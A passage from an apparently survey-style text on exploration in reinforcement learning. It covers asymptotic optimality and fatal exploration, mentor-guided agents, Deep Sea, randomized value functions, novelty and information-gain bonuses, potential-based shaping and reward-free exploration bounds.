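4. The same argument rules out any other finite number, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. If each pull destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n pulls is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

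The full proof extends this to longer plans by adding one step at a time. The twin environments here reward one more attempt, whereas those used for the dogmatic prior punish disobedience.

When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost access to it "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities, noting that psychiatric hospitals regard even a pen as dangerous. This interpretation goes beyond the theorem, which does not specify why the event became inaccessible; someone may have put a fence along the cliff, for example.

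The theorem also sets no deadline. Suppose a dangerous lever is always within reach, and the agent pulls it at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its chance of survival depends on how dangerous each pull is:

| Chance that one pull destroys the agent | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives a million steps | Survives a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| 10% | 52% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

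An agent could explore much less than this in its first trillion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. It would be safer during those steps, but asymptotic optimality would guarantee nothing about its reward during them. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behavior.

A sceptic might also object that an agent needn't take seriously a world in which the sixth pull of a useless lever brings endless reward. An agent that can rule out such worlds doesn't have to repeat every failure forever, and the theorem covers only agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. But ruling out such worlds doesn't help in the example with two environments, where both possibilities are simple and the first pull is fatal, so the agent needs safer evidence about the lever, such as a warning label it can trust.

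### Why environments with resets hide the problem

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, which here means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. In a video game that restarts after each failure, an agent can jump into every pit because each fall ends only the current round. An agent that follows the same exploration rule on a real cliff can't try again after it jumps.

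Leike shows that if environments are recoverable in this sense and the discount function meets some minor conditions, asymptotic optimality also makes average regret shrink to zero, as a designer would want. Without recoverability, an agent can be asymptotically optimal even if it has been destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is worse than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often fails only slightly on real noise, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically, because it ignores that kind of failure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues more broadly that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful, and that trial and error works only when this is true.

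### How a Bayes-optimal agent escapes

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI lacks the guarantee. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, since it stops exploring in some environments. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the consequences of continuing to explore. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

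They give a small example of an agent that stops. One action always pays 1/2. A second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that it never starts paying. The probability that it starts at step i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), so there is a 1/4 chance that it pays from step 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action once at step 0 is worth

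0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and it still pays nothing, the probability that it never will rises to 102/103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up for good. By the same calculation, a failure at step 8 or later is enough. If the action starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

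Nothing in this example is dangerous, and the agent stops only because a failed try loses it half a unit of reward. In a dangerous environment, the same calculation protects the agent only if its prior predicts the danger. In the lever example, the agent pulls the lever if it believes the chance of destruction is below 50%, whatever the true situation:

| Agent's belief that the lever is deadly | Reward per step if the lever is safe | Reward per step if the lever is deadly |
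|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |

An overconfident Bayes-optimal agent is therefore destroyed at the first pull, and an asymptotically optimal agent is destroyed eventually. A cautious Bayes-optimal agent survives but never learns whether its caution was justified. None of these agents can learn safely about a danger they can detect only by experiencing it, so the information has to come from another source.

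### Mentee, which explores by asking

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing program. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs.

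The probability that Mentee defers depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor. Mentee considers handing over for one step, two steps and so on. Considering a one-step handover can add at most 1/2 to the probability, a two-step handover 1/6 and a three-step handover 1/12, and the limits for all lengths add up to 1. These contributions shrink as Mentee learns. For instance, if Mentee starts with a uniform prior over a treatment's success rate, the first observation provides 0.28 bits of information about that rate on average. After five successes and five failures, the next observation provides 0.06 bits on average, and after fifty of each it provides 0.007.

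Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a Mentee whose horizon doesn't keep growing, provided that its priors have finite entropy and include the true environment and the mentor's true policy:

- The probability of deferring shrinks to zero.
- In the long run, the value of Mentee's policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and it may be higher.

The second result follows because Mentee learns to predict accurately how much reward its own policy earns and how much the mentor's would earn, so it would switch if the mentor's were better.

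However, this result has the same loophole as asymptotic optimality, because it compares the two policies from the agent's current position. If Mentee has already destroyed itself, the mentor could do no better from there. Mentee never explores dangerously on its own initiative, but it can still take a fatal action that it wrongly expects to be rewarded for. Cohen and colleagues say that they don't guarantee the agent's overall safety.

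They tested an approximate version in a maze of 10 by 10 cells containing walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 0.2 chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. The agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, and they planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99.

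Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The runs shared one random seed, though Cohen and colleagues report similar results with several others.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only Mentee could consult someone who knew where the traps were. Much of its caution also came from its prior. Mentee believed that entering an unexplored cell carried a 1/4 chance of losing 30 per step, or 7.5 on average, while even a dispenser gave a reward of only 0.75. A reward-maximising agent with these beliefs would avoid unexplored cells by itself, so the mentor's role was to show it where it could safely go. If Mentee had started out believing that traps were very rare, it might have walked into one while trying to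 reach a dispenser.

### What the mentor has to provide

A mentor helps only if it avoids the dangers the designer is worried about. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but a worse mentor gives a weaker guarantee. If the mentor wanders at random, the designer can count only on the reward that random wandering earns.

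There is also no limit on how many times Mentee may ask for help. If it asks with probability 1/t at step t, for example, the probability shrinks to zero, but the expected number of requests grows without limit. In the maze, the probability of deferring fell slowly, and each handover could lead the agent away from a dispenser it had already found. A human mentor would have to remain available indefinitely, although Mentee would need help for a shrinking share of the time.

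A mentor who vetoed dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise the danger. They designed Mentee for cases where the mentor can't. A person may avoid a long, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them, yet be unable to spot the danger when an agent begins it.

Stronger results are possible in simpler environments. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can keep its total regret finite if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. The agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. This doesn't work where states never recur, as in a long conversation.

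Later work has kept the mentor and also sought protection when the agent is not exploring. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies when an agent with a supervisor can have a formal guarantee against irreparable harm, and recommends a designated supervisor for high-stakes applications. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, described in the last section, addresses the weakness in Mentee's own choices by being cautious even when it is not exploring. It therefore depends even more on its mentors to discover anything better.

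## Sparse rewards: task-value exploration against novelty bonuses in experiments

Even when an agent can safely fail and start again, exploration is difficult if rewards are sparse, meaning that reward comes only after a long and specific sequence of actions. Until the agent completes such a sequence, its experience gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

A Bayes-optimal agent that has found no reward may still search, because its prior can give some probability to a distant one. Most practical agents have no such prior. They estimate each action's value from the rewards they have received, so an agent that has received only zeros will tend to estimate that every action is worth zero. A novelty bonus gives it something to pursue until it finds a reward. Exploring only for the sake of the task therefore looks weakest when rewards are sparse.

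### The Deep Sea grid

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) isolates the difficulty in a small test, usually called Deep Sea. A diver starts each episode at the top left of a square grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. Only a diver who moves right at every step reaches the chest in the bottom right corner. The chest holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb that subtracts 1, with equal probability, and its contents are the same in every episode. A complete dive to the chest also carries a total penalty of 0.01, spread over its steps.

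The agent has two buttons, and the one that moves it right differs from cell to cell. Pressing either button shows the agent which one moves it right in that cell. With 20 rows, random pressing reaches the chest about once in a million (2²⁰) episodes. With 50 rows, it takes about 10¹⁵ episodes.

The search is easily worthwhile for an agent that plans ahead. Once it knows the way, the dive that reveals the contents has an expected return of −0.01, since the treasure and the bomb cancel out. Knowing the contents is then worth 0.99 in every later episode if there is treasure and nothing if there is a bomb, or 0.495 on average. With 100 episodes still to come, the agent should look even if it thinks the probability of treasure is only slightly above 1%. If the probability is lower, it should stay away, but a novelty bonus would lead it to dive anyway.

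| Method on a 20-row grid | Average episodes needed to learn what is in the chest |
|---|---|
| Assume treasure until proved wrong | about 11 |
| Draw "treasure" or "bomb" from the posterior before each episode | about 20 |
| Press buttons at random | about 1 million |
| Maximise expected reward in the current episode | no finite average |
| Also value information that the next step will provide | no finite average |

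The last two methods fail because the agent learns the buttons in the first cell immediately. Moving right from there brings a small penalty, gives no new information about that cell and leads to a chest with an expected reward of zero, so the agent moves left from then on. It finds the chest only if it guesses every button correctly in the first episode. Osband and colleagues give this learning time as 2^N episodes for N rows in their text, but correctly list it as infinite in their table.

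Adding occasional random actions hardly helps. An agent that takes its preferred action 90% of the time and presses a random button the other 10% moves right in a familiar cell with probability 0.05. It therefore does far worse than an agent that always presses buttons at random.

The test requires "deep exploration", Osband and colleagues' term for accepting losses over several steps to reach a place where the agent can learn something. The caterpillar's walk to the bush was a one-step version of this.

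### Carrying uncertainty back through many steps

The second method in the table is Thompson sampling, and it needs a posterior over possible environments. That is easy to maintain when the only unknowns are a chest and some buttons, but not in a large problem. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues therefore sample a value function instead, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state. Their method, randomised least-squares value iteration, works as follows:

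1. The agent records every transition it has seen, with its reward.
2. Before each episode, it adds random noise to each recorded reward.
3. It fits a value function to the altered records. The value of an action is the average, over the recorded tries, of the reward, the noise and the best fitted value in the state that followed.
4. It repeats step 3 to look further ahead, keeping the same noise each time.
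5. It follows the resulting value function for the whole episode, always taking the action with the highest value.

Noise averages out as the agent repeats an action, so it remains for actions the agent has rarely tried. Because each state's value depends on the value of the next state, this noise also affects the values of familiar states that lead to unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the agent has walked a 19-step corridor 10,000 times but has opened the door at the end only once, and got no reward. It can also skip the corridor and take a guaranteed reward of 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 after a single try, so the door's is still 1, while the whole corridor's has fallen to 0.04. In about 31% of episodes, the door's sampled value is high enough for the agent to walk the corridor and try the door again. This falls to about 6% after ten unrewarded tries, and to a few episodes in a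 million after a hundred.

The agent has almost stopped exploring because it now believes the door is worth little. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the noise, which the designer chooses. When values are a weighted sum of known features and all the uncertainty is normally distributed, the right amount of noise reproduces the exact posterior. In other cases the result is an approximation, and noise that is too small makes the agent give up too soon.

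Keeping the same noise in step 4 matters because fresh draws would raise the door's estimated value in one pass and lower it in the next, and these changes would partly cancel before they reached the start of the corridor.

Osband and colleagues also prove a bound for the version that keeps a separate value for every state and action. Averaged over a particular prior, regret after L episodes grows no faster than H√(SAHL), apart from constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With those constants set to 1, the bound for a 20-row Deep Sea is about 2,500√L. The agent can lose only about 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for the first six million episodes, by which time random play would probably have found the chest. The bound is useful for larger grids, because with 50 rows it becomes informative after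 about 600 million episodes, while random play needs 10¹⁵.

### Giving an agent optimism before it has seen a reward

Adding noise to recorded rewards doesn't help an agent explore places it has no data on. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) address this problem for agents that use neural networks. They argue that an agent that has never seen a reward needs some drive that doesn't come from its data, and they call any such drive a "prior" effect, whether or not it is strictly Bayesian.

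An earlier method trains a group of networks on different random samples of the agent's experience. Before each episode the agent picks one network at random and follows it, so disagreement among the networks produces exploration. But if every reward so far has been zero, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, and the disagreement disappears.

The 2018 method adds a second network to each member of the group. This network has random weights that never change, and the member's prediction is the sum of its two networks. Training adjusts the first network until the sum matches the data, so the members' predictions agree in familiar states. In unfamiliar states, training has not yet offset the fixed network's output, and some member will usually predict a high reward. When the agent follows that member, it explores those states.

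Osband and colleagues tested this on grids of 5 to 60 rows, using a version of Deep Sea in which the chest always holds treasure but the agent isn't told this. Each agent had 20 networks and up to 500,000 episodes, and each test was run with five random seeds. All the group methods beat an agent that only added random actions, but only the one with fixed random networks could handle the largest grids. Its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the rows multiplied the time by about eight. Random play on 60 rows would need over 10¹⁸ episodes.

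The same paper reports that upper-confidence-bound methods scaled much worse, even with exact counts of the agent's visits to each state. In Deep Sea at least, an approximation to task-value exploration therefore beat count-based bonuses.

Their second test was balancing a pole on a cart. The pole starts hanging down, and the agent earns reward only while it is upright, balanced and near the centre. Moving the cart reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that has never balanced the pole has good reason to keep still. The agent with fixed random networks learned the task. Three others never earned positive reward, including one built on D4PG, then a leading method for continuous control.

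An agent with random prior networks also seeks out new states in an environment with no reward, much as an agent with a novelty bonus does. But it explores because its networks' predictions of future reward differ, so once it has learned that a region gives no reward, its interest in that region fades even if it could learn other things there. This depends on how well the networks generalise. If every new picture on a television looked unlike all the earlier ones, the fixed networks could lead to optimistic reward predictions each time, and the agent might keep watching.

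A count-based bonus can fail in a much simpler problem, because it ignores what the agent can infer. Suppose a lever's average payout is proportional to its length, and the agent has pulled a lever of length 1 a hundred times. If single payouts have a standard deviation of 1, the agent knows that lever's average to within about 0.1, so it knows the average for a lever of length 2 to within about 0.2. The count-based bonus for the longer lever is still as large as if the agent knew nothing about it.

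### Novelty on Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of sparse rewards is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which even a perfect player can go hundreds of time steps between rewards. Many published agents had scored essentially zero on it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer ran their method on the game with three seeds and found that whether the agent made progress depended on the strength of the fixed networks.

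Later in 2018, a pure novelty bonus had a more famous success there. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also uses a network with fixed random weights, but for a different purpose. The network turns each observation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions become accurate for familiar observations but stay poor for new ones, so the prediction error measures novelty. The agent receives this error as a bonus.

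Burda and colleagues reported the best results on the game at the time. To their knowledge, their method was the first to beat the average human score without copying human play or reading the game's internal state. It occasionally finished the first level. They credit part of the progress to a more flexible way of combining the bonus with the game's own reward.

Predicting features of the current picture avoids one version of the noisy television problem, because a screen that flips at random among a few pictures soon stops being novel, even though the next picture is unpredictable. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a screen with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever. With this method, the agent may also neglect places that look familiar but behave in unfamiliar ways.

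The success is only limited evidence about exploration in general. Taiga and colleagues later found that exploration bonuses gave little benefit across other Atari games. A novelty bonus works when seeking novelty also leads to reward, as it probably does in a game where the player has to get through one room after another, but the bonus provides no way to detect when it doesn't.

### Bonuses that fade as the agent becomes certain

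Novelty bonuses remained in use after these results. In 2025, Caron and colleagues described added internal rewards as perhaps the most popular approach to sparse rewards. They tried to design such a bonus to end when there is nothing left to learn.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data reduces, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself. A prediction-error bonus rewards both kinds, but information gain rewards only epistemic uncertainty.

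A simple calculation illustrates the practical difference. Suppose a screen shows one of two pictures at random with equal chances, and an agent gives up 0.02 of task reward for each step it spends watching. Each agent in the table adds its bonus to the task reward with a weight of 1. The information-gain agent initially treats every possible frequency of the two pictures as equally likely.

| Bonus for watching | After 10 views | After 100 views | The agent leaves after |
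|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | never |
| 1 / √(number of views) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 2,500 views |
| 1 / (number of views) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 50 views |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.06 | 0.007 | about 35 views |
| Value of information for the task | 0 | 0 | 0 views |

The information-gain agent leaves much sooner than most of the others, but it still watches a useless screen 35 times first. It leaves only because watching means giving up reward. Its bonus after n views is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the total bonus grows without limit as views accumulate, and an agent that gave up nothing by watching would never have a reason to leave.

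Caron and colleagues note that adding a bonus is equivalent to maximising task reward while requiring the agent to collect at least a set amount of bonus. The agent must meet this requirement even when exploring is useless. Designers can reduce the conflict between exploration and task reward by lowering the weight on the bonus over time, but a schedule based only on time does not adjust to what the agent still needs to know.

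In problems like Deep Sea, the bonus also has to affect choices made many steps earlier. A 2016 method by Houthooft and colleagues rewarded the information gained in a single step. The 2025 method learns a model of both the next state and the reward, uses it to imagine long sequences of actions, and chooses among them by their combined expected reward and information gain. Caron and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed the alternatives they tested, both on tasks with sparse rewards and on tasks that consisted only of exploring. This is evidence that planning for information works well, but it does not show that the agent should value information it can't use, because the test environments contained little useless information.

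### Shaping functions that leave the task's reward in charge

Instead of hoping that a bonus fades in time, a designer can choose its form so that it cannot change which behavior is best. Lidayan and colleagues start from a method that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and the agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays for moving back. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential φ depend on the agent's whole history h, so that it can reflect what the agent has learned as well as where it is. The bonus at step t is

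F = γ × φ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Most of the terms cancel when the agent adds up its bonuses. Over two steps the discounted total is

γφ(h₁) − φ(h₀) + γ × [γφ(h₂) − φ(h₁)] = γ²φ(h₂) − φ(h₀)

and over N steps it is γ^N × φ(h_N) − φ(h₀). The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the potential has a limit and the task never ends, the other term shrinks to zero, so no behavior can earn more total bonus than any other.

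Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus leaves the Bayes-optimal way of learning unchanged in every problem if and only if it has this form. Such a bonus can therefore help only agents that don't already calculate the value of information correctly.

One experiment tested the theorem on a system in which an outer program adjusted an agent's learning rule over many short bandit problems. Each problem had two arms, which gave a reward 10% and 90% of the time, and a limit of ten pulls. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm gave the first reward. With the potential in the formula above, the outer program found a good learning rule sooner and still converged to the best one. When it received this count directly as a bonus, it settled on an agent that kept pulling the first arm to give a reward, even when that was the 10% arm.

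An ordinary agent that plays one episode after another needs a further condition. Its history continues from one episode to the next, so the potential left at the end of an episode doesn't vanish, and the agent could distort its behavior to raise that potential. This is why the result on lever-counting bonuses described earlier required a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, and can then give no policy more than a tiny advantage. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

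The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. When nothing new happens, the formula gives a small negative bonus of (γ − 1) × φ at every step, which an agent could avoid by ending the episode early. Lidayan and colleagues therefore apply the remaining negative bonuses at the last step of a shortened episode.

Their main experiment used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag. The reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Every failed episode therefore scores exactly −200, however close the car came. They tried three bonuses with the learning algorithm PPO, using ten seeds for each:

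- **Current distance from the bottom of the valley.** The car climbed further early in training, but it then learned to avoid the flag so that it could go on collecting the bonus. The bonus was four times the distance, so at any distance above 0.25 it outweighed the −1 per step and made a longer episode more profitable.
- **Current distance as a potential.** The car had no incentive to avoid the flag, but the bonus didn't help it learn, possibly because it lost the bonus again each time it rolled back.
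- **Greatest distance so far as a potential.** Rolling back was now free, and waiting on the slope earned nothing extra. The car learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus, and it didn't learn to avoid it.

The third bonus is bounded because the track has a finite width. It still relies on the designer knowing that distance from the bottom is a sign of progress, and it rewards a new record whether or not it helps the car reach the flag.

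Lidayan and colleagues also tested their repair for prediction-error bonuses in a small noisy-television environment, a row of eight states with a television near the start and the only task reward at the far end. When the original bonus had a weight of 4 or more, the agent reliably watched television and earned almost no task reward. At a weight of 4, watching gives an average bonus of 1 per step indefinitely, because the agent can only guess the next channel. They replaced the bonus with two potentials, the best-accuracy measure described earlier and another for reaching unfamiliar states. In 20 runs, the agent with these potentials found the task reward sooner than an agent without a bonus and kept collecting it.

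### Should curiosity ignore reward altogether?

All these repairs assume that exploration exists to serve the task. Peterson and Verstynen (2022) reject this assumption in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They argue that exploration and exploitation conflict only because theorists give both the same objective. If an animal explores purely to learn and exploits purely for reward, it has two drives and needs only a rule for choosing between them. Under their rule, the animal follows its curiosity when information is worth more than reward, and otherwise seeks reward.

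They define the value of information by how much an observation changes the learner's memory, whether or not the information is useful or even true. To prevent endless curiosity, they add a boredom threshold, below which the agent ignores further learning. In the version they tested, the agent seeks reward whenever its last reward was at least as large as its last information gain minus the threshold.

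The experiments tested the rule on several bandits and a foraging task. In most of the bandits, it matched the alternatives or beat them slightly. It did much better than they did on a deceptive bandit, where the best arm's payout fell during the first 20 trials before recovering. The other methods did little better than chance on that task. The rule was also much less sensitive to its settings, earning more in total across 1,000 randomly chosen combinations.

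The rule compares bits with units of reward, but the theory doesn't specify how to convert one into the other. Suppose the agent tries an arm whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Its first success gives a reward of 1 and 0.28 bits of information, so the agent switches to seeking reward. If the experimenter instead gives 0.1 per success on every arm, the agent keeps exploring after the same success, provided the threshold is small. This change doesn't affect which arm is better, and a Bayes-optimal agent would choose exactly as before. Peterson and Verstynen assume that information and reward are equally important for survival, but that doesn't determine how many bits equal one unit of food.

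The boredom threshold could make up for this, but they can't derive it from the problem. They tuned it separately for each task and generally reported the ten best of 1,000 settings, so the agent's level of curiosity depended partly on task reward. They acknowledge that a complete theory would supply the threshold and that they have replaced one problem with another.

In the bandit tests, the supposedly independent curiosity was also about reward. According to the methods section, the agent's memory recorded combinations of states and rewards, so the information it sought was about how much reward each arm gave. Testing curiosity that ignores reward would require something irrelevant to learn, such as arms that also displayed an endless series of new pictures. Without that, the experiments can't show whether boredom would protect the agent from distraction.

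None of the rival methods calculated the value of information either. They chose by estimated reward, sometimes with an added bonus for information, novelty, variety or rarely tried arms. They probably failed on the deceptive bandit because they rely on the arms' payouts staying fixed. An agent whose prior allowed a poor arm to improve would have a task-related reason to try it again. The result does support the narrower claim that curiosity independent of estimated reward can help an agent recover when its assumptions about reward are wrong.

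## Reward-free exploration as insurance against unknown or changing tasks

An agent may also have to ignore reward while it explores because it doesn't yet know what its task will be. A household robot might spend its first night learning its way around a house and get its first instruction in the morning. Designers face a similar problem when they have to revise a reward function many times to get the behavior they want, because collecting new experience after each revision is slow.

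### Exploring first and planning afterwards

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as a problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act, and it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible. It must then use the record to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. The same record has to work for any number of reward functions.

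The environment is a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The method works as follows:

1. The agent picks a state and a step of the episode, and invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm on this reward, which produces policies that reach the state about as reliably as possible.
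2. It changes these policies so that they choose at random once they get there, and therefore try every action.
3. It repeats this for every state and step, and pools the policies.
4. It draws policies from the pool at random and records one episode with each.
5. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened in the record.
6. For each reward function that arrives, it computes a policy as if these estimates were exact.

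At a given step, the agent can ignore any state that every policy reaches with probability below ε / (2SH²). With S = 100 states, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this threshold is one in 200,000 episodes. Even if all the ignored states gave the highest reward, missing them would lower the expected return by no more than ε/2.

Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can succeed in every environment with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its single reward function from the start needs about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every task multiplies the necessary exploration by at least the number of states. With 100 states and ten steps, the second term of the upper bound is larger than the first until ε falls to about one in a million, so at practical accuracies the guarantee is much weaker than its leading term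 suggests.

A small example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms, all roughly equally likely. If the agent knows which half of the rooms give a reward of 1, it only has to estimate the chance of reaching one of them, and about 64 tries bring the average error down to 0.05. If any set of rooms might be rewarded, its estimates have to be that accurate even for the set with the largest error, which takes about 6,300 tries.

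### Preparing for a fixed number of tasks

Few designers need an agent that is ready for every conceivable task. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies an agent that must prepare for N tasks without knowing their rewards. Its algorithm, UCBZero, first gives every action the highest possible value, and the agent always takes the action with the highest current value. After taking an action, the agent moves that action's value towards the value of the next state plus a bonus that shrinks with each try. The calculation includes no reward, so an action keeps a high value only while it leads, perhaps many steps later, to actions the agent has rarely tried.

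After exploration, the agent receives a sample of each task's rewards for the steps in its record. For each task, it goes through the record again with the same kind of update, now including the rewards. The method needs at most about log N × H⁵SA/ε² episodes of exploration, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about log N × H²SA/ε². The required exploration grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks because the chance of a large error in an estimate falls exponentially with the number of tries, so a few more tries are enough to keep a thousand estimates accurate at once.

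The table leaves out the horizon, the accuracy and all constants, and uses natural logarithms.

| Tasks to prepare for | Exploration grows with | For 100 states and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One known task | S × A | 400 |
| 1,000 tasks, exploring once for all of them | S × A × log N | 2,763 |
| Every possible task, exploring once | S² × A | 40,000 |
| 1,000 tasks, exploring separately for each | S × A × N | 400,000 |

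Preparing for every possible task takes about 14 times as much exploration as preparing for 1,000. The number of tasks would have to reach around 10⁴³ before the two required the same amount. The settings also differ because Jin and colleagues give the agent the exact reward function, while Zhang and colleagues give it only sampled rewards, which is harder. With sampled rewards, no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

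Even for a single task, UCBZero has the same guarantee as the reward-using algorithm it is based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploiting what the agent knows may not speed up learning, and may only affect the reward it earns along the way. But these are worst-case guarantees. An agent that can already tell that one wing of a building is useless for its task can skip that wing, and UCBZero has no way to do so.

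The method in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) prepares for many fixed tasks with about H³SA/ε² episodes. This matches the lower bound for one known task in the same setting, up to logarithms, so the insurance seems to require no extra exploration. To prepare for every possible task, the method needs S times as many episodes. The H³SA/ε² rate is proven only for very small ε, however. With 100 states (S), four actions (A) and ten steps (H), the theorem's conditions imply that the rate applies only from about 10²⁹ episodes onwards, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method may do well with far fewer episodes, but the proof doesn't cover that range.

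### What information is worth when the task is unknown

An agent that doesn't know its task can still calculate the value of information by averaging over the tasks it might get. Suppose each of ten rooms has two doors, only one of which opens, and the agent doesn't know which. Tomorrow someone will ask for something from one of the rooms, and the agent earns 1 if it picks the right door on its first try. If it knows the request will be for room 3, checking that room's doors is worth 0.5 and checking any other room's is worth nothing. If all ten rooms are equally likely, checking each one is worth 0.05. If each check reduces the reward by 0.02, the agent checks only room 3 in the first case and all ten rooms in the second. It would skip a room that had only a 1% chance of being requested, because that check would be worth 0.005.

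Reward-free exploration extends this reasoning to every possible reward function. Once the guarantee holds, the agent can get within ε of the best return for any of them. Complete knowledge of the environment could therefore add at most ε per episode to its expected return, whatever the probabilities of the tasks. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) targets this remaining gain more directly and improves on the bound of Jin and colleagues. Its agent reduces the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, instead of learning to reach each state separately.

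Unlike open-ended curiosity, this exploration ends when the agent reaches the accuracy the designer asked for. Halving ε roughly quadruples the leading term, and an ε of zero would mean exploring forever. A television that flips at random among 50 pictures adds 50 states, and the agent has to learn roughly how often each one appears before it stops watching, since a later task could reward one of them. If the television never repeats a picture, the number of states is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

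The agent also learns much that it may never use. In the ten-room example, only one of the ten checks helps with tomorrow's request. The worst-case guarantee is even more wasteful, because it covers very unlikely tasks as thoroughly as likely ones.

### Experiments with pretraining

These bounds assume that the agent can count its states, which is impossible when its observations are camera images. Researchers have tested the same two-phase idea experimentally, calling it unsupervised pretraining.

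*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a model of its environment while exploring without reward. Its exploration objective is related to expected information gain. The agent later uses the model to solve tasks with little or no further practice. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems, it had the best results at the time among agents with no practice on the task. On some tasks it came close to Dreamer, a leading agent that learns from the task's reward, and with some practice it eventually matched or beat Dreamer.

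Research groups had tested such methods in different ways, so Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built *URLB*, a common benchmark with 12 tasks in three simulated domains. None of the eight leading methods they tried solved it. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) later reported nearly optimal performance on the version in which the agent sees only images.

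According to the 2022 paper, the benchmark's environment is almost identical in pretraining and testing, which makes things easier for agents that learn a model. The result is therefore good evidence that pretraining helps with a new task in a familiar environment. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar environments, though pretraining still helped on a second benchmark that changed the environment's appearance and added disturbances.

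### Six kinds of curiosity in simulated mazes

If an agent has to explore without a task, the designer still has to choose what it should look for. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, in *Merits of curiosity*, compared six artificial rewards:

| Reward | What the agent seeks |
|---|---|
| Novelty | States it has rarely visited |
| Surprise | Transitions it considered unlikely |
| Information gain | Observations that change its model of the environment |
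| Empowerment | States from which its actions have varied and predictable results |
| Maximum occupancy principle | Unlikely transitions, combined with varied actions |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | States that are hard to reach from anywhere but its present position |

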